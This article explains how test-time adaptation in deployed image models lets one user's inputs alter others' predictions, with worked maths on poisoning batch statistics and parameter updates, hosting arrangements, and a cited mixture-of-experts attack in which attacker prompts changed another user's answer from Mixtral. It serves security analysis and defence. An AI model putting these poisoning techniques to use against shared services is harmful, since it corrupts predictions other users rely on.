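# Security risks of test-time adaptation in deployed machine learning models

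## How a deployed model adapts to unlabeled inputs

Test-time adaptation (TTA) methods change a trained machine learning model after deployment, using the unlabeled inputs it receives in ordinary use. They aim to keep the model accurate when those inputs differ from its training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, but some covers object detection and labelling every pixel of a street scene. This adaptation also creates a security risk, because one person's inputs can change the predictions that other people receive. How far that influence reaches depends on which part of the model changes and whether the change outlasts the inputs that caused it, and the main methods differ on both points.

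### Distribution shift and the missing labels

Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, illustrate the difficulty with traffic signs. Suppose a company trains a classifier on photographs of signs in clear daylight and then installs it in cars. On a foggy morning, the cameras produce pictures that are paler and flatter than any in the training set, and the classifier makes more mistakes. This is an example of distribution shift, a gap between the training data and the inputs a model receives in use. More specifically, it is covariate shift, because the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Most methods for adapting over long periods address covariate shift, according to a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*.

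*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why collecting foggy pictures, paying people to label them and retraining the model is often no help. The car needs a prediction before anyone can gather and label the new data. Whoever runs the model may not have the training data, because developers sometimes release a model without it for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit. And processing a large training set again during use may take too much computation. That leaves only the model and the stream of unlabeled inputs, which is the sequence that reaches the model over time.

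Even without labels, a batch of foggy pictures (a batch is the group of inputs a model processes in one pass) contains evidence of how fog has shifted the model's internal features. The model's uncertainty is also a rough gauge of its error. Wang and colleagues found that, on corrupted pictures, more confident predictions had lower error rates and heavier corruption went with less confident predictions.

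Researchers measure the results mainly on three benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. Each contains test images from an existing dataset, with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes respectively, artificially corrupted in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four of blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, for a total of 75 conditions. The baseline is the frozen model, which is the source model (the trained model before any adaptation) run unchanged on the same corrupted images.

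### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

The simplest form of TTA works through a component that many image models already contain. As a picture passes through the layers of a deep network, each layer turns it into a set of internal features, or channels. A batch normalisation layer rescales each channel separately. For a feature value $x$ it outputs

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

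where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that channel, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are ordinary parameters that training sets. In a frozen model all of these numbers are constants, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ describe the training data.

Adaptation by recomputed statistics replaces the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ in each layer with the mean and variance of the current batch as it passes through. Suppose a channel has a training mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, and fog lowers its values on four pictures to 3, 3, 5 and 5. With the stored statistics, the layer outputs −3.5, −3.5, −2.5 and −2.5, all far below the values that the later layers received in training. The batch has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so with recomputed statistics the outputs are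 −1, −1, 1 and 1. This removes the shift caused by the fog but keeps the difference between the two pairs of pictures, which the later layers need.

Recomputing the mean and variance for each batch involves no loss function and changes no parameters. Its effect lasts for only one batch, since the next batch has its own statistics. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) show this in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. They ran a model with recomputed statistics through a long stream in which Gaussian noise appeared twice, separated by 160 batches of other corruptions, and its accuracy on the noise was 72.46% both times.

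The method depends on the batch's size and mix of classes. Averages over few pictures are noisy. In the same study, mean accuracy over a set of moderate and severe corruptions rose from 82.27% with batches of 32 to 83.62% with batches of 512. The mix matters because if all the pictures in the invented example had values near 5, the batch mean would also be near 5, and subtracting it would remove the evidence that distinguished those pictures. Real streams often lack a varied mix. Maharana and colleagues give the example of consecutive frames from a car's camera, in which the same few kinds of object dominate.

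One way round small batches is to blend the old statistics with the new. The survey gives a formula in which the source mean has weight $N_0/(N_0+n)$ and the batch mean $n/(N_0+n)$, where $n$ is the number of test inputs and $N_0$ a constant that someone must choose. DUA (dynamic unsupervised adaptation), which *The Norm Must Go On* (2021) introduced, keeps a running average and can therefore work from one picture at a time. As Cong and colleagues set it out, DUA first makes a small batch out of the single picture by flipping, cropping and rotating it, and computes that batch's mean $\mu_t$. It then updates its stored mean:

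$$\hat\mu_t = \big(1-(\rho_t+\xi)\big)\,\hat\mu_{t-1} + (\rho_t+\xi)\,\mu_t, \qquad \rho_t = w\,\rho_{t-1},\quad \rho_0 = 0.1$$

The variance follows the same rule. The decay factor $w$ lies between 0 and 1, so the weight of a new picture shrinks as the stream goes on, but never below the floor $\xi$. With $w=0.9$ and $\xi=0.01$, for instance, the first picture would enter the average with a weight of 10% and the fiftieth with about 1%. DUA needs no gradients and does not change $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Unlike with plain recomputation, every picture affects the statistics used for all later pictures.

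### Entropy minimisation

Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues and still the standard point of comparison, adds a learning step to recomputed statistics. Its loss is the entropy of the model's predictions. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. For each batch, Tent recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ and issues its predictions. It then averages the entropy of those predictions and takes one gradient step on the scales and shifts, $\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\partial H/\partial\gamma$ and likewise for $\beta$, with $\eta$ the learning rate. Everything else in the network stays fixed. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the restriction is deliberate: when Wang and colleagues let the whole network move,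 it never did better than the frozen model.

The new statistics affect the batch they were computed from. The gradient step comes after the model has returned its predictions for that batch, so it affects only later batches. The altered scales and shifts persist and accumulate unless someone resets the model.

What the gradient step does to a prediction follows from a short calculation. The network's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, $z_j$ for each class, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Under softmax, $\partial p_c/\partial z_j$ equals $p_j(1-p_j)$ when $c=j$ and $-p_c p_j$ otherwise. Putting this into the definition of $H$ gives

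$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -p_j\,(\log p_j + H)$$

Gradient descent moves against this derivative, so it raises $z_j$ when $\log p_j > -H$ and lowers it when $\log p_j < -H$. Classes that already have relatively high probability gain more and the rest lose, regardless of which label is correct.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives 70% to "stop sign" and 30% to "speed limit". The gap between the logits is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$, and the entropy is 0.611. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the leading logit is $-0.7 \times (-0.357 + 0.611) = -0.178$. If the classifier's only output is the gap, one gradient step to reduce entropy at learning rate 1 raises the gap to about 1.025 and the probability of "stop sign" to about 0.74. Four more steps would raise the probability to 0.87. If the classifier has two separate outputs, the logits move in opposite directions, and the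 probability reaches 0.77 after one step.

These figures are the same whether the picture shows a stop sign or a speed limit. The step strengthens a correct prediction if the picture shows a stop sign, but if it shows a speed limit, the step makes a wrong prediction harder to overturn. Further steps continue in the same direction, because with two classes the gradient always favours whichever is ahead. In a real network the step changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ rather than the logits of one picture, so it also affects other inputs with similar features. The method assumes that confident predictions are mostly right. Wang and colleagues had good evidence for this on corrupted images, but they also report a case where adaptation increased errors. A model trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset misread 71.3% of house numbers photographed from the street, and after Tent had adapted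 it to them it misread 79.8%.

### Self-training and averaged teachers

Self-training treats the model's own prediction as if it were the true label, a pseudo-label, and trains on it. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, distinguish hard pseudo-labels, which name a single class, from soft ones, which keep the whole set of probabilities. Either way the trouble is that some of the labels are wrong. RPL (robust pseudo-labelling), a method from 2021, responds with a loss that reacts less to doubtful labels. In the account of Cong and colleagues, RPL updates the same scales and shifts as Tent by minimising, over a batch of $B$ inputs,

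$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{1-p_i^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to its own top class for input $i$, and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0 this becomes the usual cross-entropy loss, and at $q=1$ it is simply $1-p_i$. Differentiating shows the point of the constant: the push on the top logit has size $p^q(1-p)$. For a shaky prediction with $p=0.4$ that is 0.6 under cross-entropy but only 0.24 at $q=1$. A doubtful label thus has less pull, though it still pulls towards the class that was already ahead. RPL's changes persist from batch to batch, as Tent's do.

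Consistency regularisation asks the model to agree with something steadier than its latest prediction. CoTTA, which *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) presented as a method for conditions that keep changing, runs two copies of the source model. Maharana and colleagues describe the procedure. One copy, the student, learns by gradient descent; its loss is the cross-entropy between its own class probabilities and those of the other copy, the teacher. When the source model is unsure about an input, CoTTA makes the target steadier by averaging the teacher's predictions over several altered versions of the picture. The teacher never takes a gradient step. After each batch its parameters become

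$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

with $\lambda$ typically 0.999. At that setting, if the student's parameters jumped to new values and stayed there, the teacher would need about 690 updates to cover half the distance. A brief run of bad pseudo-labels therefore barely moves it, while a long run does. CoTTA also resets a small random share of the weights to their source values at each step.

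Tent and RPL update only the normalisation layers, while CoTTA updates every parameter of the network (*Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts*, 2022). CoTTA's changes persist in both copies of the network, except where random resets undo them.

### Test-time training on an auxiliary task

Test-time training (TTT), introduced in 2020, trains the model on a second task that needs no human labels, instead of on the model's own predictions. Usually, the system rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the model to predict the angle, using the rotation it applied as the correct answer.

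TTT requires the developer to prepare the model during training. Cong and colleagues describe a Y-shaped network in which a shared feature extractor leads into two branches, one for the real classification task and one that predicts the rotation. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. When a picture arrives after deployment, TTT minimises the rotation loss on it, which changes the feature extractor and the rotation branch but not the classification branch. The model then classifies the picture with the updated extractor. A picture can therefore influence its own prediction through a gradient step, which does not happen in Tent's default scheme.

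TTT has an online version, which carries the updated parameters forward from image to image, and an offline version, which restarts from the source model for each image. Cong and colleagues concentrate on the online version because it is much more accurate. Training on labels that need no human annotation can still do harm. Features that get better at predicting angles may not get better at distinguishing signs, and Wang and colleagues warn that too much progress on a substitute task could interfere with the real one.

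### Gains over a frozen model

The gains are large on the standard benchmarks. The figures below, from the survey by Maharana and colleagues, are error rates in per cent for models that adapt through a sequence of corruptions at the highest severity without a reset. The survey collected them from the original publications and earlier comparative studies, so small differences between rows mean little.

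| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5 | 46.5 | 82.0 |
| Recomputed statistics | 20.4 | 35.8 | 65.2 |
| Tent | 20.7 | 34.2 | 62.5 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 30.5 | 56.2 |

Much of the improvement comes from recomputing the statistics alone. On CIFAR-10-C, this more than halves the frozen model's error, and CoTTA, a much more elaborate method, lowers it by another four percentage points.

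Results at the highest severity make TTA look more useful than it is under milder shifts, however, because a frozen model does worst there. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C on one widely used source model, starting afresh for each condition. Tent raised mean accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and recomputed statistics raised it by 12.2. Tent's gain grew from 4 points at the lowest severity (86.9% to 90.9%) to 25 at the highest (56.5% to 81.4%). Tent lowered accuracy in six conditions and recomputed statistics did so in seven, nearly all of them mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the frozen model already handled well. These losses were small, such as 1.1 points for Tent on slightly brightened images. Operators therefore have good reason to adapt if they expect severe shift, but little to gain if their inputs resemble the training data.

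The gains also depend on the type of model and the task. Maharana and colleagues report results for pixel labelling in fog, rain, snow and darkness, scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions. The frozen model scored 56.7%, recomputed statistics 55.3% and Tent 54.2%, while CoTTA reached 59.3%. The survey attributes this to the network's lack of batch normalisation. Its layers normalise each input separately, so methods built on batch statistics lack the main thing they adjust. In object detection, *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) likewise found that recomputed statistics and Tent did considerably worse than the unadapted detector on corrupted pictures, while self-training methods improved on it.

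### Error accumulation and collapse without an attacker

Persistent adaptation can fail even without an attacker. A wrong prediction produces a gradient step in the wrong direction, and the updated parameters make similar mistakes more likely and more confident. Those mistakes then supply the signal for the next step. Researchers call this gradual build-up error accumulation, and *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes TTA's sensitivity to wrong pseudo-labels as confirmation bias. In the extreme case, the model collapses and gives nearly every input the same few labels. The entropy loss does not prevent this, since a model that labels every picture "stop sign" with complete certainty has an average entropy of zero, the best possible value. Wang and colleagues make all the inputs in a batch share the same scales and shifts, which blocks a cruder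 version of the problem in which each prediction sharpens independently, but giving every input the same label is still possible under this constraint.

Signs of this process appear early. In the survey's CIFAR-10-C results, Tent has a lower error than recomputed statistics on Gaussian noise, the first corruption in the sequence (24.8% against 28.1%). By the twelfth, contrast, its error is higher (20.3% against 12.6%), although it leads again on the last one. On the eleventh, brightness, Tent's 12.2% error is worse than the frozen model's 9.3%. This also helps explain why, on average, Tent beats recomputed statistics when Guha Majumdar and Saha restart it for every condition, but loses its advantage on the same benchmark when it runs without restarts.

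Over longer streams, adaptation can leave a model less accurate than if it had never adapted. Maharana and colleagues report that Tent, running without a reset, can exceed 50% error after ten rounds of the CIFAR-10-C sequence, compared with 43.5% for the frozen model. They attribute this to noisy self-generated labels, whose errors compound, and to Tent having no way to preserve the source model's knowledge. High-entropy inputs, those the model is uncertain about, seem to cause a disproportionate share of the harm. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), an earlier survey, cites a finding that adapting on them can reduce accuracy.

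Guha Majumdar and Saha, however, tested for collapse in a stream of 256 batches at the highest severity, with no reset, and found none. Tent improved slightly when a corruption returned, from 74.4% to 76.4% on Gaussian noise. The two results can be reconciled because the streams differ so much in length. Ten rounds of CIFAR-10-C contain 1.5 million images, or 7,500 batches at the usual size of 200, about thirty times as many as in the test that found no decline. The shorter stream also used only six of the fifteen corruptions. Tent is therefore probably safe for a few hundred batches of this kind, but there is good reason to doubt that it is safe over several thousand.

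CoTTA holds up better over ten rounds, according to the survey, but an averaged teacher delays bad updates rather than discarding them. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) extended the sequence to 100 loops of CIFAR-10-C and set the teacher to update ten times more slowly than usual, with $\lambda$ at 0.9999. CoTTA's accuracy still eventually dropped below that of the paper's proposed alternative. A deployed model may face a stream of any length, with no stopping point for adaptation set in advance.

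## How one input can change the prediction on another

A frozen model processes each picture separately. When a traffic-sign classifier receives a stop sign in a batch with 199 other pictures, every number it applies to the stop sign (weights, stored means and variances, scales and shifts) was fixed during training, so the other pictures don't affect the prediction. Adaptation makes some of those numbers depend on the other pictures, which gives anyone who supplies one of those pictures some influence over the stop sign's prediction.

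### The loss of independence

Write $\theta_s$ for everything training fixed in the source model, including the stored statistics. A frozen model computes

$$\hat y_i = f(x_i;\theta_s)$$

while an adapting model computes

$$\hat y_i = f\big(x_i;\,\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the inputs it has adapted to. Depending on the method, these may be the other members of the batch, earlier inputs in the stream, or both.

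Batch normalisation was deliberately designed to keep each prediction independent of other inputs at inference. During training, the layer takes its mean and variance from the current batch, so the output for one example depends on the others. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the layer, reports that this dependence helped the network to generalise, but calls it "neither necessary nor desirable during inference", when the output should depend only on the input. With stored values for $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, the layer becomes a fixed linear function of that input alone, $y = ax+b$. *Batch Renormalization* (2017), which tried to make the layer less reliant on batches, describes stored averages as standard practice at inference.

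Recomputing the normalization statistics after deployment makes each prediction depend on the other inputs in its batch again. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) proposed doing this in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, for systems that already process inputs in batches for speed, and noted that it takes a one-line code change. In a footnote, they describe the dependence as a measurement problem. Because predictions in the same batch are no longer independent, an average error over many images but few batches may be less reliable than it looks. They expected the effect to be modest when batches are small relative to the test set. But their analysis assumes that all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and an attacker who designs inputs to disturb the other predictions violates that assumption.

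Wu and colleagues classify TTA as transductive learning, a term from Vapnik's *Statistical Learning Theory* (1998). Conventional, or inductive, learning derives a general rule from training data and applies it to each new input. Transductive learning also uses the inputs that need predictions to work out those predictions. The other foggy pictures in a batch can help with a given picture only by affecting its prediction, and a malicious input in the batch can affect it in the same way.

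### Batch statistics and parameter updates

Wu and colleagues identify two routes by which this influence travels. One runs through the batch statistics. If the inputs in a batch produce the values $z_1,\dots,z_n$ in some channel, the layer computes

$$\mu=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n z_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n (z_j-\mu)^2$$

The layer rescales every value in the batch with these two numbers, so changing any $z_j$ changes the output for all the other inputs. If the layer simply recomputes the two numbers for each batch, the change does not affect later batches.

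The other route runs through parameter updates. Written out input by input, Tent's step on the scale is

$$\gamma_t=\gamma_{t-1}-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial\gamma}$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy of the prediction on input $j$. Each input contributes one term to the sum, and the model applies the new scale to every later input, whoever sent it.

Whether a contribution helps or harms a later input depends on the directions of two gradients. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of $H_j$ with respect to the adaptable parameters, and let $g_v$ be the gradient of the later input's true classification loss $\ell_v$. For a small step, input $j$ changes that loss by approximately

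$$\Delta\ell_v\approx-\frac{\eta}{n}\,g_j\cdot g_v$$

The loss falls if the gradients point in similar directions and rises if they point in opposite ones, so an attacker wants inputs for which their inner product is negative. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives a condition of this kind for when TTT helps. For a convex model, roughly, the gradients of the rotation task and the classification task must be correlated.

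Some optimisers prolong the effect. Cong and colleagues ran Tent with a momentum factor of 0.9, so each gradient enters the next update at 90% of its strength, the one after at 81%, and so on. Its total contribution is ten times that of a single step. An operator who restored $\gamma$ and $\beta$ but kept the optimiser's stored momentum would therefore leave some of the old influence in place.

The two routes can also combine. Distorted batch statistics change the batch's predictions and therefore the entropy gradients, so they can have a lasting effect on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ even though the statistics last for only one batch. In DUA the statistics themselves persist, because it keeps a running average of them. Cong and colleagues used a lower limit of 0.005 for the weight of a new picture. Once the weight had reached that limit, half of one picture's contribution would remain after 138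 more pictures.

### When the update takes effect

Whether a model updates its parameters before or after it predicts determines which predictions a malicious input can change through that update. In the single-pass version of Tent, which Wang and colleagues use by default, the model predicts first and then takes the gradient step. A malicious input can therefore affect other predictions in its batch only through the normalization statistics, and predictions in later batches only through the parameter update.

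If the model runs the batch again after the update, a malicious input can affect the other predictions in its batch through both the batch statistics and the updated parameters. Wu and colleagues describe TTA in general this way, with the update before the prediction, so results for "Tent" may concern two different schedules. Tent also has an offline version, which adapts to the whole test set before repeating the predictions. This version lowered the error on ImageNet-C from 44.0% to 42.3%, but it also lets an input that arrives after the victim's change the victim's prediction.

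Another variant, which Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) call episodic in *MEMO*, restores the source model after every batch. It has to update the model before predicting, because the reset would erase any later update before it could affect a prediction.

| Method and schedule | What can affect other inputs in the batch | What can affect later inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | nothing | nothing |
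| Recomputed statistics | $\mu,\sigma^2$ | nothing |
| Tent, single pass | $\mu,\sigma^2$ | $\gamma,\beta$ |
| Tent, update first | $\mu,\sigma^2,\gamma,\beta$ | $\gamma,\beta$ |
| Tent, episodic | $\mu,\sigma^2,\gamma,\beta$ | nothing |
| DUA, one picture at a time | no other inputs present | running $\mu,\sigma^2$ |
| Online TTT, one picture at a time | no other inputs present | feature extractor |

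*MedBN* (2024), which proposes a defence, attributes the risk to adapting before predicting. This is accurate for the statistics, because the layer needs a mean and variance before it can produce any output. But postponing the gradient step only moves its effect from the current batch to later ones. The order of arrival also matters, because in a single-pass stream a malicious input in a later batch cannot change a prediction the model has already returned. Su and colleagues include attack order among the assumptions that a realistic risk assessment has to examine.

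### Ten malicious inputs in a batch of 200

A small calculation shows how the statistics route works. Take one channel in a batch of 200 pictures. The 190 benign pictures produce values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an attacker has supplied ten pictures that each produce a value of 8. Let $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, and ignore $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\mu=\frac{190\times 0+10\times 8}{200}=0.4$$

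$$\sigma^2=\frac{190\times 1+10\times 64}{200}-0.4^2=3.99$$

so the standard deviation is about 2.0. Without the malicious pictures, a benign value of 1.0 would pass through the layer unchanged. Now it becomes $(1.0-0.4)/2.0=0.30$. A benign value of 0.2 becomes $(0.2-0.4)/2.0=-0.10$.

The change of sign matters because, in the original design, batch normalisation sits immediately before the network's nonlinearity. In many image models this is a ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The value of 0.2 would have passed through, but −0.10 becomes zero, so the next layer receives no signal from that feature. If the benign values follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them lie between 0 and 0.4 and also become zero. Larger positive values stay positive but shrink by more than half. An attacker can also switch on a feature that should have been off. Ten values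 of −8 would bring the mean down to −0.4 and turn a benign −0.2 into 0.10.

More generally, if a share $\alpha$ of the batch is malicious and every malicious value equals $a$,

$$\mu=\alpha a,\qquad \sigma^2=(1-\alpha)+\alpha(1-\alpha)a^2$$

As $a$ grows, all the benign outputs converge on $-\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, which is −0.23 when 5% of the batch is malicious. With $a=80$, for instance, benign values of 0.2 and 1.0 become −0.22 and −0.17, so the channel barely distinguishes them. A single malicious picture with a value of 80 would raise the mean to 0.4, as the ten pictures did, and the standard deviation to 5.7. The median in the original example would move only to about 0.07, so using a median is a possible remedy.

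Real attackers have less control than the example suggests. They choose pixel values, which must be valid colours, and the earlier layers determine what those pixels produce in a given channel. A change in one channel also may not alter the final label. But the disturbance spreads through the network, because each normalisation layer passes on its altered outputs and the next computes new statistics from them. The 26-layer residual network that Wu and colleagues attacked contains 28 normalisation layers.

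In convolutional layers, the mean and variance also pool values from every position in the picture. A batch of 200 pictures with 8-by-8 feature maps supplies 12,800 values per channel, 64 from each picture. An attacker can therefore raise a picture's contribution to the mean by changing many positions slightly or a few positions strongly. Wu and colleagues' Distribution Invading Attack, which searches for suitable pictures, usually ignores the parameter update and still succeeds, so changing the batch statistics can be enough by itself.

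The mean and variance can also shift without malicious intent. For example, a user whose camera overexposed ten pictures could shift them without aiming at a particular result.

### Evasion and training-time poisoning

Security research on machine learning has long studied two other attacks. In evasion, the attacker alters the input that is to receive the wrong answer, for example by adding faint noise to a picture. In training-time poisoning, the attacker alters the data from which the developer trains the model. With $x_v$ for the victim's input, $D$ for the training data, $x_m$ for the attacker's own input and $\delta$ for the attacker's alteration, the three cases are

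$$\text{evasion: } f(x_v+\delta;\,\theta_s)$$

$$\text{training-time poisoning: } f\big(x_v;\,\theta_s(D+\delta)\big)$$

$$\text{attack on an adapting model: } f\big(x_v;\,\theta(x_m+\delta,\dots)\big)$$

In the last case, the victim's picture and the training data are both untouched. Users can prevent evasion by protecting their own inputs from tampering, and developers can prevent training-time poisoning by getting data from a reliable source and keeping it secure. Wu and colleagues point out that neither precaution helps if the harmful input arrives after deployment as someone else's ordinary request.

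Wu and colleagues also argue that the attack is easier to mount, since operators are less likely to monitor incoming inputs than training data. Easier access is plausible, but Cong and colleagues give several reasons why the attack may be less likely to succeed. Training processes a poisoned example many times and can adjust all the model's parameters in response, whereas TTA usually makes one pass and changes only some of them. Benign inputs also keep adapting the model and may counteract the harm. Finally, the attacker cannot assume that the model is the same as it was after training, because every input since deployment may have changed it.

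### Where the boundary lies

When a model adapts to one input at a time, other inputs cannot affect its prediction, provided that nothing carries over. Zhang and colleagues' method, MEMO, makes altered copies of a picture, averages the model's predictions on them and takes one gradient step to reduce the entropy of that average, which is low only when the model confidently gives the copies the same label. It then classifies the original picture and adapts to the next one independently. By default, it also mixes the picture's own normalisation statistics with those from training in a ratio of 1 to 16. The copies influence one another, but they all come from the same picture. The offline version of TTT, which takes ten gradient steps on copies of each picture, also prevents one picture from affecting the prediction on another.

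Isolating inputs with a reset reduces the accuracy gained from adaptation. Cong and colleagues tested TTT on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. On foggy pictures, the frozen model was right 71.4% of the time. Adapting to each picture alone and then resetting raised this to 73.9%, but a model that had first adapted to 1,000 other foggy pictures reached 81.9%. On the contrast corruption, the corresponding figures were 83.6%, 84.0% and 88.4%. Most of the gain came from the other pictures, which in a shared service would be other people's inputs.

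Even if a model receives inputs one at a time, one input can affect predictions on later ones unless the model is reset after each input. Wu and colleagues exempt single-input methods from this risk because, they write, these methods make an independent prediction on each input. They cite the DUA paper as one example, but the exemption is wrong for DUA because, as Cong and colleagues point out, a disturbance to its running averages continues to affect later inputs. Online TTT has the same weakness because it keeps its updated feature extractor.

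In a model without batch normalisation, one input cannot affect the prediction on another through batch statistics, but it may still do so through parameter updates. Sun and colleagues built TTT on group normalisation, which computes statistics within each image, because batch statistics are inaccurate when a batch holds only copies of one image. Cong and colleagues attacked online TTT models of this design, and in one case ten malicious inputs reduced accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. Wu and colleagues note that their attack must include the parameter update when the target model has no batch normalisation, though it can otherwise leave the update out.

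Putting only one user's inputs in each batch keeps them from affecting the statistics used for another user's. Under Tent, however, the scales and shifts learned from one user's batch still apply to the next user's, unless the operator resets them or keeps a separate set for each user. Users with few pictures would also lose accuracy, since small batches give noisy statistics. On CORe50, a collection of object images from 11 different settings, *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* found that recomputing the statistics from small batches could do worse than no adaptation. And if a firm screens all its customers' uploads through a single account, one customer's picture can still affect the prediction on another's.

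A server can batch requests to a frozen model without letting one input affect the prediction on another. Nado and colleagues observe that modern hardware is most efficient on batches of hundreds or thousands of inputs, so requests from different users may well pass through a network together. If the normalisation layers use their stored statistics, each input gets the prediction it would have received alone, apart from possible rounding differences. A one-line change that makes those layers recompute their statistics from the current batch is enough to make each prediction depend on the other inputs, even if the server, the grouping and the trained parameters stay the same.

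## Who shares an adapting model in cloud and other hosted settings

To change another user's prediction, an attacker has to get an input into the same batch as that user's input, or into the same stream before it. Papers on these attacks usually assume this is possible. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) assumes a shared TTA service whose batches mix inputs from the attacker and other sources, and notes that Wu and colleagues, Cong and colleagues, and Su and colleagues use the same scenario. How realistic this scenario is depends on how model servers group requests and on whether an operator would have good reason to let customers share an adapting model.

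### How a server forms batches

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which runs trained models, combines separate requests into batches as they arrive, a feature called dynamic batching. According to NVIDIA's *Batchers*, the server by default keeps one queue per model, takes requests in order of arrival and makes each batch as large as it can, up to a maximum set by the operator. It does not wait for more requests unless the operator allows a delay (NVIDIA's example is 100 microseconds). None of these defaults depends on who sent a request, so a busy service will often batch strangers' inputs together. To keep customers apart, an operator can write a custom rule for which requests may join a batch.

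The gain in speed can be large. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Batching & Concurrent Model Execution* reports that, with 16 requests in progress at once, dynamic batching raised the throughput of a text-recognition model from 975 to 3,188 images a second. 95% of requests finished within 10.6 milliseconds, down from 34.0. With only two requests at a time, batching made almost no difference (956 against 998 images a second).

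Grouping is harmless if the model treats each input independently. NVIDIA's *Concurrent Model Execution* defines a stateless model as one that keeps nothing between requests, so that each inference is independent of all the others. NVIDIA intends dynamic batching for these models and gives image classifiers and object detectors as examples. A frozen classifier fits the definition, but Tent does not, because its scales and shifts carry over from batch to batch. A classifier that recomputes its statistics for each batch is harder to categorize, since it keeps nothing afterward but each prediction depends on the rest of the batch. NVIDIA describes a similar case, a recurrent network that processes the elements of a batch as one sequence. This network counts as stateless, but operators cannot use dynamic batching with it because it is designed for batches whose elements all come from the same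 request. The same reasoning rules out dynamic batching for a classifier that recomputes its statistics. However, the operator chooses the batching method in a configuration file, and someone who thinks of image classifiers as stateless could easily leave dynamic batching on after switching to recomputed statistics.

Even when a model's parameters are fixed, one user's prompt can affect another user's output. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and some implementations cap the number of tokens that an expert accepts from one batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, used this cap to change the output for another user's prompt. They added a cap of 38 tokens for a batch of 96 tokens to Mixtral-8×7B, a language model with eight experts per layer and no cap by default.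 The victim's prompt asked for 1+1 and came last of eight, and the researchers controlled the other seven. Their prompts filled an expert that the victim's prompt would have used, and the most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. The attack failed when the cap was at least half the batch, when the victim's prompt came first, and when the order was random. Hayes and colleagues call this a toy setting and say it is unclear whether deployed models face a practical risk.

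For an adapting classifier, the chance that an attacker and a victim share a batch depends on traffic and batch size. If pictures arrive in random order and the attacker sends 5% of them, a batch of 200 contains ten malicious pictures on average, and fewer than one batch in 20,000 contains none. With batches of eight, the maximum in NVIDIA's test, about two thirds contain none, but a single malicious picture makes up an eighth of any batch it reaches. On a service that handles 3,000 pictures a second, the attacker would have to send 540,000 pictures an hour to make up 5% of traffic, which would cost money and might attract attention. An attacker who knows roughly when the victim's picture will arrive needs to send only a short burst of pictures.

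### Five ways to host an adapting model

An operator who adapts a model for many customers has to decide which customers' inputs share a batch and which customers share the learned changes. The table shows how far the effects of a malicious input can spread through batch statistics and through parameter updates under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Reach through batch statistics | Reach through parameter updates |
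|---|---|---|
| Shared batches, lasting updates | everyone in the batch | everyone in later batches; also the current batch if the model updates before predicting |
| Shared batches, reset after each | everyone in the batch | the current batch, if the model updates before predicting |
| Separate batches, shared lasting updates | the attacker's own batch | every customer's later batches |
| Separate model state and batches for each customer | the attacker's own batch | the attacker's own later batches |
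| Each request alone, reset after each | the attacker's own request | the attacker's own request |

If the operator resets the model after every shared batch, the attacker's inputs have to be in the victim's batch, and the attacker can influence the model only through that batch. If customers have separate batches but share lasting updates, the attacker can submit inputs hours before the victim does, but the effect has to survive the updates made from other customers' inputs in between.

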